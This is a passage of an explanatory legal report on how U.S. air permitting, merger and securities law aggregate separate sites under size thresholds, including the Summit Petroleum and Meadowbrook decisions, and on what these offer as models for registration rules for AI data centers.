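# Source aggregation rules in air permitting, merger notification and securities reporting as models for AI data center rules

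## Thresholds, splitting and the three-part test for a single source

Many laws apply only above a certain size. A factory needs a stricter permit once it can emit a set number of tons of a pollutant, and companies must notify the government of a merger once the deal is worth a set amount. Laws like these need an aggregation rule, which tells officials when to add separate sites, assets or holdings together before comparing the total with the threshold. Suppose a duty starts at 100 units, and an owner who wants 120 builds two sites of 60. The duty applies only if officials count the two sites together.

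Splitting is the division of one undertaking into parts that each fall below the threshold, and it can happen for ordinary business reasons. Companies build in phases, lease adjacent land as it becomes available, and set up a subsidiary for each project because lenders ask for one. Officials can seldom prove that a company meant to avoid a threshold, so aggregation rules depend mostly on observable facts: who owns the sites, how far apart they are, and what happens there. An owner can rearrange any of these facts, and much of the law in this area concerns how difficult and expensive that should be.

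United States air-pollution law has had an aggregation rule since 1980, and people have argued over its few words in letters and lawsuits for four decades. Merger law and securities law have aggregation rules too. These rules are now relevant to AI data centers, the large buildings full of computers in which companies train and run AI models. Many data centers have diesel generators for power cuts and some run their own gas turbines, so they need air permits. Governments have also considered compute facility rules, which would make owners register, report or obtain a license once a facility's computing capacity passes a threshold. Anyone drafting such a rule has to decide how to treat an owner with two sites that are each below the threshold but together exceed it.

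### What air permitting counts

The Clean Air Act is the main federal statute on air pollution, and two of its permit programs depend on adding up a source's emissions. New Source Review (NSR) requires a company to get a permit before it builds a major source of pollution or changes one in a way that significantly increases emissions. Title V requires the owner of a major source to hold an operating permit for as long as the source runs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes the federal rules for both programs. State and local agencies issue most air permits for data centers, according to EPA's web page *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* (last updated October 1, 2026).

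Major-source NSR takes one of two forms, depending on local air quality. Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) applies to pollutants for which the area meets the national standards, and aims to keep clean air from getting much dirtier. A stricter program, nonattainment NSR, applies to pollutants for which the area fails the standards. A large project may need both kinds of review if, for example, its county meets the standard for soot but not for ozone.

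These programs apply to stationary sources, which the statute defines as any building, structure, facility or installation that emits or may emit an air pollutant. The definition leaves open whether a campus of eight data halls is one source or eight. The answer can decide which permit the owner needs, because a source is major only if it reaches the program's threshold in tons per year.

Under PSD, the threshold is 100 tons a year for twenty-eight types of plant that Congress listed, including cement plants, steel mills and the larger steam power plants that burn fossil fuel. For any other source, it is 250 tons a year (*42 USC 7479*). Data centers are not on the list, so a data center with no listed plant on its grounds is subject to the 250-ton threshold. Officials count each pollutant separately, so a site that could emit 200 tons of nitrogen oxides and 200 tons of carbon monoxide a year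 is below that threshold.

The Title V threshold is generally 100 tons, whatever the type of source. The usual NSR threshold in areas that fail an air standard is also 100 tons. For the pollutants that form ozone, however, it drops as the air gets worse, to 50 tons in areas that EPA classes as serious, 25 in severe areas and 10 in extreme ones. Whether a building counts as a major source can therefore depend on which county it is in.

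A company that proposes a major source under PSD must install the best available control technology, which the permitting authority chooses case by case. It must show by computer modeling that the new emissions will not violate an air standard or use up more than a fixed margin of the clean air that remains. It must also assess the effects on soils, vegetation and visibility, and the public can comment. Under the Act, the authority has a year to decide once the application is complete, and the company may not begin construction until then. (EPA proposed in May 2026 to redefine what counts as beginning construction.) In an area that fails a standard, the company must match the lowest emission rate that anyone achieves with that kind of equipment, with little regard to cost, and must obtain offsetting reductions from other sources. A minor source usually needs only a state construction permit,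 with a shorter review. A developer in a hurry to open a data center may value the time saved more than the money saved.

The thresholds are measured in tons of potential to emit, which is the most a source could emit under its design and any enforceable limits, not what it emitted last year. EPA at first wanted to measure potential emissions before any pollution controls. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that reading in June 1979 and held that the calculation must account for control equipment in the design, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Alabama Power Co. v. Costle* (1979).

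EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Workshop Manual* (1980), which the agency used to train officials and applicants in its new rules, sets out the method. The engineer calculates the emissions from each piece of equipment running continuously at full capacity all year, subtracts what the control equipment removes, lowers the figure to reflect any limit the government can enforce, and adds up the results for the whole source. In the manual's examples, a citrus dryer that works only in the growing season is counted as running all year unless its permit forbids operation in the off months. A boiler able to burn 200 million British thermal units of fuel an hour can be counted at half that rate if its permit caps it at 100 million and a fuel meter keeps a continuous record, but not if the owner merely states an intention to run it below capacity.

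This method would greatly overstate emissions from emergency generators, which stand idle nearly all the time. EPA therefore advised permit writers in 1995 to assume 500 hours of operation a year, unless the owner or the permitting authority can justify another figure, for instance from records of local power cuts. A hypothetical generator that emits 30 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour could emit about 131 tons over the 8,760 hours of a full year, but only 7.5 tons over 500 hours. A data center with forty such generators would still have the potential to emit 300 tons a year, making it a major source under PSD even if the power never fails.

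Its owner can avoid major-source requirements by accepting a limit on operating hours. If the permit caps every generator at 300 hours a year, the total falls to 180 tons, which is below the PSD threshold but above the 100-ton Title V threshold. A cap of 150 hours brings the total to 90 tons, below both. A source that would be major by design but stays below the threshold through enforceable limits is called a synthetic minor source. EPA accepts this practice, and its data center page links to guidance on how owners "may legally avoid" Title V this way.

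A generator's actual running hours can still differ from its hours on paper. During hot weather in spring and summer 2026, the Department of Energy issued emergency orders to grid operators and other energy providers. Some required data centers to run their backup generators as a last resort before the operator declared a severe grid emergency. EPA treats this as emergency operation, which its separate engine standards do not limit.

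An hours limit may prevent the owner from running the generators when they are wanted. The other way to get below 250 tons is to have two data centers with twenty generators each. Each data center could emit 150 tons, so neither would need a special limit to stay minor under PSD. Whether this works depends on the definition of a single source.

### Alabama Power and the 1980 rule

Congress created PSD in 1977 without defining "source" in that part of the Act. EPA defined it by regulation in 1978. The definition covered buildings and installations, and also "equipment", "operation" and any "combination thereof", so long as they were on contiguous or adjacent land and had the same owner or operator. Industry and environmental groups both sued over the rules, and the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears most challenges to national air regulations, decided the case, *Alabama Power Co. v.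 Costle*, in 1979.

Circuit Judge Wilkey wrote the part of the opinion on sources. Industry argued that the extra words would let EPA regulate almost any productive activity, from mining and forestry to trains and ships. EPA answered that it thought it prudent to err on the side of inclusiveness. Wilkey agreed with industry because Congress had already defined a stationary source, in the Act's section on performance standards for new equipment, using the words "building, structure, facility, or installation." He saw no sign that Congress meant anything wider for PSD, and he struck the additions.

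Industry lost its more ambitious argument that EPA could not group process units by proximity or ownership at all. Had it won, splitting would have been automatic, and a refinery with thirty heaters would have been thirty sources, each measured alone against the threshold. The same court had already held in *ASARCO v. EPA* that, for the performance standards, EPA could not stretch "source" to cover an entire plant. Wilkey declined to extend that holding to PSD. The statute described fourteen of the source types listed for PSD as "plants", so Congress plainly expected regulators to treat a whole plant as one source. He told EPA to redefine the four nouns so that it could combine industrial activities, where appropriate, "according to considerations such as proximity and ownership".

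Forty years of permitting have rested on that instruction, though Wilkey did not say how near facilities must be to each other or how much ownership they must share. He left it to later courts to judge EPA's criteria as the agency applied them to particular sites. He did ask EPA to give explicit notice of how it would treat ships unloading at a terminal and "long-line" operations such as pipelines, railroads and transmission lines, where one owner's property may run for hundreds of miles.

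Wilkey sided with EPA on the 250-ton threshold. Some of the listed types of plant have a minimum size, and industry argued that plants below it should be exempt from PSD altogether. EPA held that the catch-all still covered them if they could emit 250 tons. Wilkey found the statute's wording ambiguous but its legislative history clearly in EPA's favor. He added that pollution control should focus on how much a source pollutes, whatever its industrial output. Anyone who writes a threshold has to choose what it measures before deciding how to aggregate sources.

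The opinion also gave owners a reason to want aggregation. Wilkey upheld what regulators call the bubble, which means that when a plant changes, officials look at the net effect across the whole source. If an owner shuts a boiler that emitted 80 tons and starts a new one that emits 90, the increase is 10 tons. If the two boilers belong to separate sources, the owner gets no credit for the closure and the increase is 90 tons. So in air permitting, the owner of an old plant may argue for a broad definition of the source, while the owner of a new one argues for a narrow one. A plain duty to register computing capacity would offer no such credit, so nearly all owners close to the threshold would probably argue for separation.

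EPA's new rule, published on August 7, 1980, defines a building, structure, facility or installation as all the pollutant-emitting activities that meet three conditions. In the wording of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permit requirements* (2006), the activities must "belong to the same industrial grouping", be located "on one or more contiguous or adjacent properties", and be "under the control of the same person (or persons under common control)". EPA later used the same three conditions for Title V and said it intended the two definitions to work alike.

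The industrial grouping comes from the Standard Industrial Classification (SIC), a federal catalogue that assigns every business activity a code. EPA uses only the first two digits, which identify a broad "major group". For example, major group 28 covers all chemicals and allied products. Contiguous properties touch, while adjacent properties need only be near each other. Neither the Act nor the permitting regulations define control, as EPA (2018) acknowledged in a letter to Pennsylvania's environmental regulator, and officials judge it case by case.

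In the preamble to its 1980 rule, EPA summed up what it thought the court wanted and explained that the three conditions together would approximate a "common sense notion of a plant". The agency and others have quoted the phrase ever since, often as if the court had set it as the test, but it does not appear in Wilkey's discussion of the source definition. The difference matters a little, because an agency's explanation is weaker support for an argument than a court's holding, and the regulation's text is stronger than either.

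Two things that EPA left out in 1980 shaped the later disputes. *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations* (Idsal 2019), a memorandum from the acting head of EPA's air office, reviews the agency's reasoning. EPA had considered a test of functional interrelationship, based on whether two operations work together, but rejected it because it would have "embroiled the agency in numerous, fine-grained analyses". It chose to rely on the industry code instead, since anyone can look up a code. EPA also declined to set a distance. It could not yet say how far apart activities had to be to count separately, though it did not intend to join sites many miles apart merely because they lay along one pipeline or power line.

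So the 1980 rule combined one fairly mechanical condition with two loose ones. Separate disputes have since arisen over how near is near enough, how much influence amounts to control, and which industry a data center's turbines belong to.

The answers can also differ between states. A state that runs its own permit program must use the federal definition or show that its own is at least as stringent. A state with an EPA-approved program still has discretion to interpret "adjacent", and Idsal said such states did not have to follow her reading. EPA does expect agencies that issue permits under delegated federal authority to follow her reading.

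### The three conditions applied to two data centers

Suppose one company owns and runs both of the data centers with twenty generators each, the two are across a road from each other, and both belong to the same two-digit group. All three conditions hold, so the permitting authority counts them as a single source emitting 300 tons, 150 from each, and requires a PSD permit.

If any one of the three conditions fails, the sites are separate sources, however strongly the other two are met. If an unrelated company owns and runs the building across the road, the control condition fails, and the authority has two minor sources of 150 tons each, even though the neighbors breathe the same air either way. If the same company owns both buildings but the other one is at the far end of the state, the proximity condition fails and the result is the same. If the company owns the building across the road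 but it is a commercial bakery with ovens that can emit 150 tons, the industry condition fails, because computer services are in major group 73 and food products are in group 20.

The three-part test is generous to owners who want to stay below a threshold, because they need to defeat only one condition. It also lets regulators leave ordinary neighbors alone. Proximity alone would make every industrial park a single source, and control alone would do the same to every national chain.

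The three-part test is often easy to apply. In its 1980 training manual, EPA predicted that the property boundary and the owner's name would usually be enough to identify a single source, and that industry codes would rarely divide a site. It gave the example of a chemical complex that makes polyethylene, vinyl chloride and many other compounds in separate equipment, but counts as one source because all of it falls under industry code 28.

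Hard cases have still accumulated. EPA's *Single Source Determination*, an index of the agency's letters and memoranda, lists more than fifty documents and the issues each addressed, though EPA warns that the list may be incomplete. Only one entry, on the Watts Bar nuclear plant and a neighboring fossil-fuel plant, names all three conditions. Most of the others involve one or two. They include a brewery and the land where its waste went, two boat factories in Florida, several businesses at one airport, and many landfills whose gas another company collects and burns. A 2001 letter addressed whether diesel backup generators and a chemical plant were under common control. A data center raises a similar question when someone else owns its power supply.

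The conditions vary even within air law. The Act has a separate definition of a major source for hazardous air pollutants, a list of especially toxic substances, with thresholds of 10 tons of any one substance or 25 tons of several together. Officials applying it ask only whether the activities lie within a contiguous area and under common control. The industry code is irrelevant, so the company with the data center and the bakery would have to add their toxic emissions together if the two sites formed one contiguous area. Congress and EPA have kept this rule alongside the one with an industry condition for decades.

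Aggregation also matters after the first permit. Once a source is major, a change that adds 40 tons a year of nitrogen oxides triggers PSD review again, unless reductions elsewhere in the source offset it. A new data hall with the potential to emit 60 tons a year would not need that review on its own, but it would if officials counted it as part of a major source next door.

An owner can also split a project over time. Suppose the company in the example builds one data center of 150 tons and adds the other three years later. The original source was minor and the addition is below 250 tons by itself, so the addition escapes PSD even though the two now make one source of 300 tons. EPA handles this under a separate doctrine, which combines changes that an owner presents as distinct if they are substantially related. Officials need that doctrine because the source definition covers location and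 ownership, and they can't determine from it alone whether two building phases were one project. Data center developers often build a campus in phases, so a compute facility rule would need to define both when facilities count as one source and when phases count as one project.

### What compute facility rules count

The United States has come closest to a federal rule on compute facilities with a reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report it, including its location and computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a cluster was a set of machines that met three conditions. They had to be in a single data center, be connected directly or through other machines in the set by network links of more than 100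 gigabits per second, and have a combined theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for training AI. That capacity equals roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard AI processor of the time, at the 16-bit precision then common in training.

That definition of a cluster does not mention ownership, which determined only who had to report. An owner with 60 percent of the threshold in each of two data centers had no cluster to report, even if the buildings shared a fence, because the machines were not in a single data center. The order did not say whether two buildings on one campus could be a single data center. Air regulators had been answering that question since 1980 with the words "contiguous or adjacent".

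The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. It kept the capacity threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data center. A fast enough network link could then join two buildings into one cluster at any distance. This was a kind of aggregation rule, and arguably suited computing better than a property line, since a fast network lets machines in different buildings work on one training run. But the proposal did not add up clusters that one company kept on separate networks. An owner could have stayed below the capacity threshold by leaving clusters unconnected or linking them at a lower speed. Commerce had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025.

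The closest duty in the European Union concerns energy. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a regulation that the European Commission adopted in March 2024, owners and operators of data centers must report energy and water use each year if the installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. That threshold covers facilities far smaller than any used to train a leading AI model. The directive's definition of a data center includes both a single structure and a group of structures. This allows some aggregation on a campus, but the definition has no distance limit and no test of common control, so it gives little guidance on whether to count two 300-kilowatt buildings with related owners together.

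Other AI laws use computing thresholds without counting facilities. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total. The number of buildings used makes no difference, so a developer cannot avoid the presumption by dividing the hardware between sites. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, also bases its threshold on model training but sets it at 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

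SB 53 contains an aggregation rule, but it applies to revenue. The law's heaviest duties fall on a developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. An affiliate is any person who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, so a company cannot get below the threshold by moving its sales into a subsidiary. Neither the 2023 order nor the 2024 proposal had a comparable provision for computing capacity. A parent company could therefore have held two clusters, each at 60 percent of the reporting threshold, through two subsidiaries or in its own name, and owed no report on either.

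## Summit Petroleum and the meaning of adjacent

EPA's 1980 rule left officials to decide how near two properties must be to count as adjacent. For much of the next forty years, EPA considered how the operations on the two sites were related as well as the distance between them. It could treat plants several miles apart as one source if they worked together, and unrelated plants less than a mile apart as separate sources.

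EPA had rejected a test of functional interrelationship when it wrote the rule, but within ten months it was using one anyway.

### How working together came to count as being near

In June 1981 an EPA regional office asked headquarters whether two General Motors plants in Lansing, Michigan, were one source. Headquarters replied in a memo, *PSD Definition of Source* (1981), which put the plants about a mile apart. A dedicated railroad line ran between them, and GM operated them together to produce one line of cars. Nobody disputed that they were in the same industry and had the same owner. In a digest of the memo, EPA said it called the plants adjacent because of their "unique set up."

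GM may not have minded, because EPA also concluded that the company's planned change would cause no creditable increase in emissions and so needed no PSD review.

The setup turned out not to be unique. By 2010 EPA had used similar reasoning for many other sites, some of them much farther apart. The judges in the Sixth Circuit's *Summit Petroleum Corporation v. EPA* (2012), the case that eventually rejected the practice, collected these examples:

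| Year | Sites | Distance | Link | EPA's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Parts of a Shell refinery complex | 1.8 miles | Pipeline | One source |
| 1981 | Two General Motors plants | About 1 mile | Railroad | One source |
| 1996 | A brewery and its landfarm | 6 miles | Landfarm integral to the brewery's operation | One source |
| 1997 | A pump station and a minerals plant in Utah | 21.5 miles | Channel carrying raw materials | One source |
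| 1998 | Two steel mill sites | 3.7 miles | Interdependent operations, past treatment as one source | One source |
| 1999 | A mine and its processing plant in Colorado | 35 to 40 miles | Pipeline | Distance alone does not rule out one source |
| 1999 | Two gasoline terminals | 0.9 miles | None | Separate sources |
| 2010 | Facilities in Minnesota | 3 miles | Daily transport of materials | One source |

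The gasoline terminals were the closest pair on the list and the only pair that EPA treated as separate sources. In 2001 EPA staff suggested that officials ask whether the owner had placed the facilities so that they could work together, whether materials and people routinely traveled between them, and whether the owner had split one production process across them. An official could answer all three questions without knowing how far apart the facilities were.

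### A gas plant and a hundred wells

Summit Petroleum produced natural gas around Rosebush, Michigan. The gas there is "sour", meaning it contains hydrogen sulfide, and Summit ran a "sweetening" plant to remove it. About a hundred wells fed the plant through underground pipelines. Summit owned the plant, the wells and the pipelines, but not the land in between.

The wells were spread across some 43 square miles, from 500 feet to eight miles from the plant. If evenly spaced, they would have been about two-thirds of a mile apart. No well site shared a boundary with the plant or with another well. Flares burned off waste gas to relieve pressure, and the nearest was half a mile from the plant.

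The plant could emit just under 100 tons a year of sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which kept it below the Title V threshold. Each well could emit far less, but the plant and any single well together could emit more than 100 tons of sulfur dioxide. Summit therefore needed a permit if even one of its hundred wells counted as part of the plant.

Most of the operation was on the Isabella Reservation of the Saginaw Chippewa Tribe, where EPA, rather than Michigan, runs the permit program. Summit and the state asked EPA for a source determination in January 2005. Everyone agreed that the plant and wells belonged to the same industrial grouping, that Summit controlled them all, and that the sites were not contiguous, so the only remaining question was whether they were "adjacent".

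EPA took more than four years to decide, and its policy changed during that time. In January 2007 William Wehrum, the acting head of its air office, issued a memo for the oil and gas industry that made proximity the most informative factor. He considered two sites close if they touched or were a short distance apart, such as across a highway or a city block. That April, EPA told Summit that the plant and wells seemed to fit the common sense notion of a plant, but that it could not yet reach a conclusion under Wehrum's memo, and it asked for a map.

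In September 2009 EPA decided that the plant, wells and flares were one source. Two weeks later Gina McCarthy, then head of its air office, withdrew Wehrum's memo. She wrote that proximity might still be the overwhelming factor in some cases, but that officials had to check first whether other factors were relevant. EPA confirmed its decision in October 2010, reasoning that the plant, wells and flares worked as a single unit to make a single product. The process had taken at least twenty-five conference calls and, according to the judges, a large amount of paperwork.

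### The majority and the dissent

Under the precedents that governed the case, a court had to accept an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation unless that reading was plainly wrong. EPA argued that "adjacent" was ambiguous because no one had ever attached a specific distance to it. Whether a mile is close depends on whether someone is driving or throwing a softball. EPA reasoned that it could not decide whether two sites were close without knowing how they operated together.

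Judge Suhrheinrich, writing for himself and Judge Clay, accepted that how close adjacent things must be depends on context, since both states and houses can be adjacent. But he held that adjacency always concerns physical proximity. A pipeline may let two sites eight miles apart work together, but that does not make them adjacent. Every dictionary he consulted defined the word by nearness, and he found no authority that defined it by function. He therefore held that the word was unambiguous on this point, gave EPA's reading no deference, and dismissed the three decades of letters EPA cited as "a longstanding error".

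He added that EPA would have lost even if "adjacent" were ambiguous, because of what the agency had done in 1980. I think this is the stronger half of the opinion.

EPA had then considered function as an extra condition, alongside proximity and ownership, to exclude activities that those two would wrongly combine. It would have had no reason to consider this if proximity already included function. In the later letters, EPA also used function for the opposite purpose, to include sites that were too far apart to be near in any ordinary sense.

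Judge Moore dissented, writing that EPA had never claimed that related sites were adjacent no matter how far apart they were. It had asked for a map and noted that a dozen or more wells appeared to be within a mile of the plant. In her account, EPA considered function only to help it judge whether a given distance was close enough, a question no dictionary can settle. EPA had declined in 1980 to require a functional link in every case, but she thought that left it free to consider one where it was useful. The General Motors memo, written so soon after the rule, suggested to her that EPA had understood the rule this way from the start.

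Moore also objected to the majority's use of *Rapanos v. United States*, a 2006 Supreme Court case about wetlands. Suhrheinrich had quoted its statement that "adjacent" is not ambiguous between touching and merely nearby. Moore restored the words he had left out, which limited the remark to the Court's use of "adjacent" in an earlier wetlands case. She was right. The shortened quotation is also too broad, because it implies that "adjacent" means touching, in which case the word would add nothing to "contiguous".

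The court sent the case back for EPA to decide whether the wells were close enough to the plant, without finding that they were too far away. Moore pointed out that the agency was free to reach the same result. The nearest well was 500 feet from the plant, and combining the plant with a single well was enough to create a major source.

### What each test misses

Moore warned that the ruling would let oil and gas companies "gerrymander" their way out of Title V. A company could space its wells far enough apart, with other people's land in between, and operate as before because the pipelines would still deliver the gas. A functional test catches this kind of splitting because an owner can fairly easily put a second building a mile away, but can't easily make the two buildings independent if the reason for having both is that they work together. The test can also avoid combining neighboring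 sites that are unrelated, like the gasoline terminals.

The drawback is that owners can't tell in advance where a source ends. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry group that filed a brief supporting Summit, argued that pipelines connect nearly every oil and gas facility to others, so the principle has little foreseeable limit. Each new well could also reopen the question. EPA's letter about a mine and a plant at least 35 miles apart suggests that the worry had some basis.

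Moore thought Summit's own case was easy because each well supplied only Summit's plant, the plant took gas from nowhere else, and EPA had recognized the connection in its first reply. She attributed the delay to ordinary bureaucracy, but the correspondence points to a further cause: EPA had no rule for weighing how closely sites worked together against how far apart they were. In April 2007 it knew that Summit's sites worked together and still could not tell the company whether they were adjacent.

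A fixed maximum distance would have removed much of that difficulty, but the majority did not set one. Moore observed that judging Summit's wells by distance alone could take more than a hundred separate decisions, each as subjective as the functional analysis the majority disliked. Her objection applies to any distance test without a numerical limit.

### The attempt to confine the ruling

In December 2012 EPA told its regional offices to follow *Summit* in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. Elsewhere it would keep to its "longstanding practice of considering interrelatedness" (directive quoted by the American College of Environmental Lawyers). As a result, wells and pipelines that counted as one source in Indiana could count as many in Michigan.

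An industry group, the National Environmental Development Association's Clean Air Project, sued on behalf of members outside the four states. It argued that they faced a stricter test than their competitors inside those states. The D.C. Circuit agreed that this was a competitive injury and struck down the directive in *Nat'l Env. Dev. Assoc. v. EPA* (2014).

EPA had relied on a doctrine called nonacquiescence, which allows a federal agency to decline to follow an appeals court's ruling outside that court's territory. Holland & Knight (2014) explains that the doctrine did not help EPA because the agency's own regulations required it to treat the regions consistently. The court did not decide whether the directive violated the Clean Air Act, and it did not address what "adjacent" means.

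EPA could therefore solve the problem by changing its consistency regulations. It did so in August 2016, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the change in 2018, as Idsal recounts. The meaning of "adjacent" remained open outside the Sixth Circuit.

### A quarter mile and shared equipment

In 2016, EPA defined "adjacent" for the oil and gas sector. The preamble to its rule, *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units in the Oil and Natural Gas Sector*, explains why *Summit* did not prevent this. The Sixth Circuit had rejected EPA's interpretation of a word that the regulation left undefined, whereas an agency that defines a word through formal rulemaking can give it a special meaning. Regulators who want function to count can therefore avoid much of the argument in *Summit* by saying so in the text of the rule.

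EPA had proposed two versions in September 2015. Its preferred version would have combined all of a company's oil and gas equipment within a quarter mile. The alternative would also have allowed officials to add more distant equipment that worked exclusively with the rest. EPA thought it was copying the quarter mile from several states, but commenters said it had misread those states' rules. The states used the distance as an outer limit and decided case by case what to combine within it.

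The final rule is closer to what the states were doing. Under the rule, which took effect on August 2, 2016, officials combine separate oil and gas sites only if they are within a quarter mile of each other and share equipment for processing or storing the oil or gas, such as tanks, separators or dehydrators. Two wells that only feed the same pipeline remain separate. The conditions on common control and industrial grouping still apply.

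EPA added the shared-equipment condition because distance alone would have joined unrelated sites. The control condition already excludes other companies' wells, but one company may have many wells close together that operate independently. A quarter mile corresponds to a 40-acre lease, a common spacing for wells, so these wells could easily fall within that distance of each other. Combining them would not produce anything resembling a plant, and officials might have to redraw the source whenever a well changed hands. Oil and gas sites often have no fence or obvious boundary, and their layout doesn't show what belongs together as a refinery's does, so a shared tank is better evidence of a connection.

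EPA also had to decide where to measure from. Several states preferred the property boundary because it matters most for air quality. Companies replied that boundaries in an oil field are hard to find, and EPA chose the center of the equipment, which anyone can locate by GPS.

A harder problem was what EPA called "daisy chaining". If each site is within a quarter mile of the next, forty-one sites in a row could form a single source ten miles long. EPA ruled this out by measuring from the site with the shared equipment. In its example, site A has storage tanks, and wells B and D are each within a quarter mile of A and send water to its tanks, so A, B and D are one source. Well C is within a quarter mile of B but more than a quarter mile from A, so it is a separate source even if it also sends water to A's tanks.

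Well C shows what an owner can gain by building just past the line. One commenter predicted that companies would spread out for this reason and disturb more land. EPA thought this unlikely because the location of the minerals, state spacing rules and the landowner's terms have more influence on where companies drill. This reasoning is specific to drilling, and a business with more freedom to choose its sites could more easily build past the line.

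Under the 2016 rule, Summit would probably still have needed a permit. Its nearest well was much less than a quarter mile from the plant that processed its gas, and together the two emitted more than 100 tons. The wells several miles away would not have counted toward the total.

### Proximity alone for other industries

Idsal's memo of November 2019 covers every other industry, including data centers. It treats properties that do not touch as adjacent only if they are nearby, side by side or neighboring, with some allowance for a strip such as a right of way between them. Whether the properties are functionally related is irrelevant. Idsal thought that proximity alone was unlikely to combine too many operations into one source in most other industries, so she did not add a shared-equipment condition. She also declined to set a distance, and wrote that the right one may vary by industry.

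The change does not always favor owners. Suppose a company has two data centers across a street from each other, with separate power supplies and separate customers. They are adjacent under Idsal's reading, but an official who followed the gasoline terminal letter might have treated them as separate sources. If they were instead a mile apart and connected by a private power line, the reasoning in the General Motors memo would favor treating them as one source, while under Idsal's reading they are probably two. At half a mile, the owner would be uncertain, as Moore predicted, and would have to ask an official.

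Idsal advised officials to apply her reading to new decisions and generally leave old ones alone. She particularly discouraged companies from asking to be treated as separate sources if they had earlier claimed to be a single source to get credit for reductions.

EPA could reverse the memo more easily than the 2016 rule, because the memo is guidance that did not go through rulemaking. Wehrum's memo lasted less than three years. Idsal also did not call the functional approach unlawful outside the Sixth Circuit, so a later administration could return to it.

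The memo nevertheless appears to stand in late 2026. EPA's web page for it, *"Adjacent" Guidance* (2019), last updated in November 2025, still presents it as final guidance. A note from the law firm Jackson Walker, *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*, also describes it as still in effect. EPA's New Source Review proposal of May 2026 concerns a different question: what site work a developer may begin before getting a permit, according to Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026).

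States with EPA-approved permit programs need not follow the memo. Idsal recommended that states in the Sixth Circuit consider *Summit*, but elsewhere a state may still consider whether two data centers work together when deciding if they are adjacent. A state may also set a specific distance, which EPA declined to do. Virginia has set distance bands for data centers.

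## Meadowbrook and the meaning of common control

Two adjacent sites are separate sources if different people control them. A company that needs a power plant or a waste treatment plant next door can therefore keep its emissions total down by having another company own that plant. The two companies normally sign a contract so that each can rely on the other, and officials must then decide whether the contract amounts to control.

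EPA changed its interpretation of common control in April 2018, in a letter about a Pennsylvania landfill and a gas plant called Meadowbrook. EPA now lists that letter and an October 2018 follow-up among its guidance for data centers.

### A landfill and the gas plant next door

Landfills give off gas as waste rots. Federal standards require many landfills to collect this gas and either burn it in a flare or send it for treatment and use. Keystone Sanitary Landfill already had flares. Meadowbrook Energy, a separate company, planned a plant on the adjoining property that would turn the gas into pipeline-quality natural gas for use as vehicle fuel.

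EPA relied on Meadowbrook's description of the arrangement. A pipeline would connect the sites. Keystone would own it up to a handover point, and Meadowbrook would own the rest. Neither company owned any part of the other, and neither could run, close or restrict the other's facility. Meadowbrook would provide labor or money to improve the landfill's gas collection system, but Keystone would direct the work.

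Meadowbrook had the right to buy all of Keystone's gas and expected to do so, but it was required to take only as much as it could process. Its plant would have more capacity than Keystone could fill, and it was looking for other suppliers. If Meadowbrook could not take the gas, shutoff valves would redirect it to Keystone's flares, and Keystone had to keep enough flares to burn all of its gas.

The properties touched, and both businesses fell into the same industrial grouping. Landfills and the plants that use their gas usually do, because one major group covers electric, gas and sanitary services (Mezzacappa and Sullivan, 2015). Common control was therefore the only condition in doubt, and Pennsylvania's regulator asked EPA about it in February 2018.

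### From power to influence

EPA first explained what it meant by control in September 1980, a month after it published the three-part test. It used a definition from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as its guide. Under that definition, control is "the power to direct or cause the direction of" an organization's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or anything else. A company can therefore control a plant without owning any of it. The definition sets no minimum ownership percentage, while under the merger notification rules a 50 percent holding is enough for control.

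Over the following decades, EPA officials came to treat influence as a form of control. In 1995, a regional office cited Webster's dictionary for the idea that control includes "restraining or directing influence". A 1996 memo on military bases used similar words and extended them to influence over production levels. Officials also developed a list of signs that two companies were under common control: shared workers, managers, administration, equipment, by-products or responsibility for pollution control, and one plant's dependence on the other.

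Contracts could establish that dependence by requiring one company to buy all or part of what another produced, or to produce all or part of what another needed. In some cases, EPA found common control solely because companies with such ties could influence each other.

At the Ocean County Landfill in New Jersey, for example, Manchester Renewable Power ran engines that burned landfill gas to generate electricity. The landfill's parent company, Atlantic Pier, had owned some of the engines through a subsidiary, Ocean Energy, until Manchester bought the subsidiary in 2006. In its *Common Control Determination for Ocean County Landfill* (2009), EPA accepted that common ownership had ended but still decided that the landfill and engines were one source.

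EPA began by presuming that a company operating on another's property is under common control with it. Manchester's engines were on Atlantic Pier's land, so the companies had to prove otherwise. The agency defended this presumption in its *Order Denying Petition Requesting That the Administrator Reopen Title V Operating Permit*, which concerned a landfill in New York, arguing that companies rarely set up on each other's land without such a relationship. That may be true of landfills, but in a shared data center, where several customers run equipment in one landlord's building, the presumption would apply to every tenant.

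EPA also listed four facts that supported its finding:

- Manchester could not transfer or pledge the Ocean Energy shares without Atlantic Pier's approval, and Atlantic Pier could demand them back if Manchester broke the contract or certain agreements expired.
- The landfill was Manchester's only source of fuel. Under the gas contracts, all of the landfill's gas went to Manchester's engines, and Manchester had to buy all the gas delivered.
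- Manchester needed written consent from an Atlantic Pier subsidiary before it could sell gas to anyone else.
- The companies had financial interests in each other beyond the price of the gas, including shared tax credits.

These facts gave Atlantic Pier a good deal of leverage, but EPA did not identify any right to decide how Manchester ran its engines or controlled their pollution.

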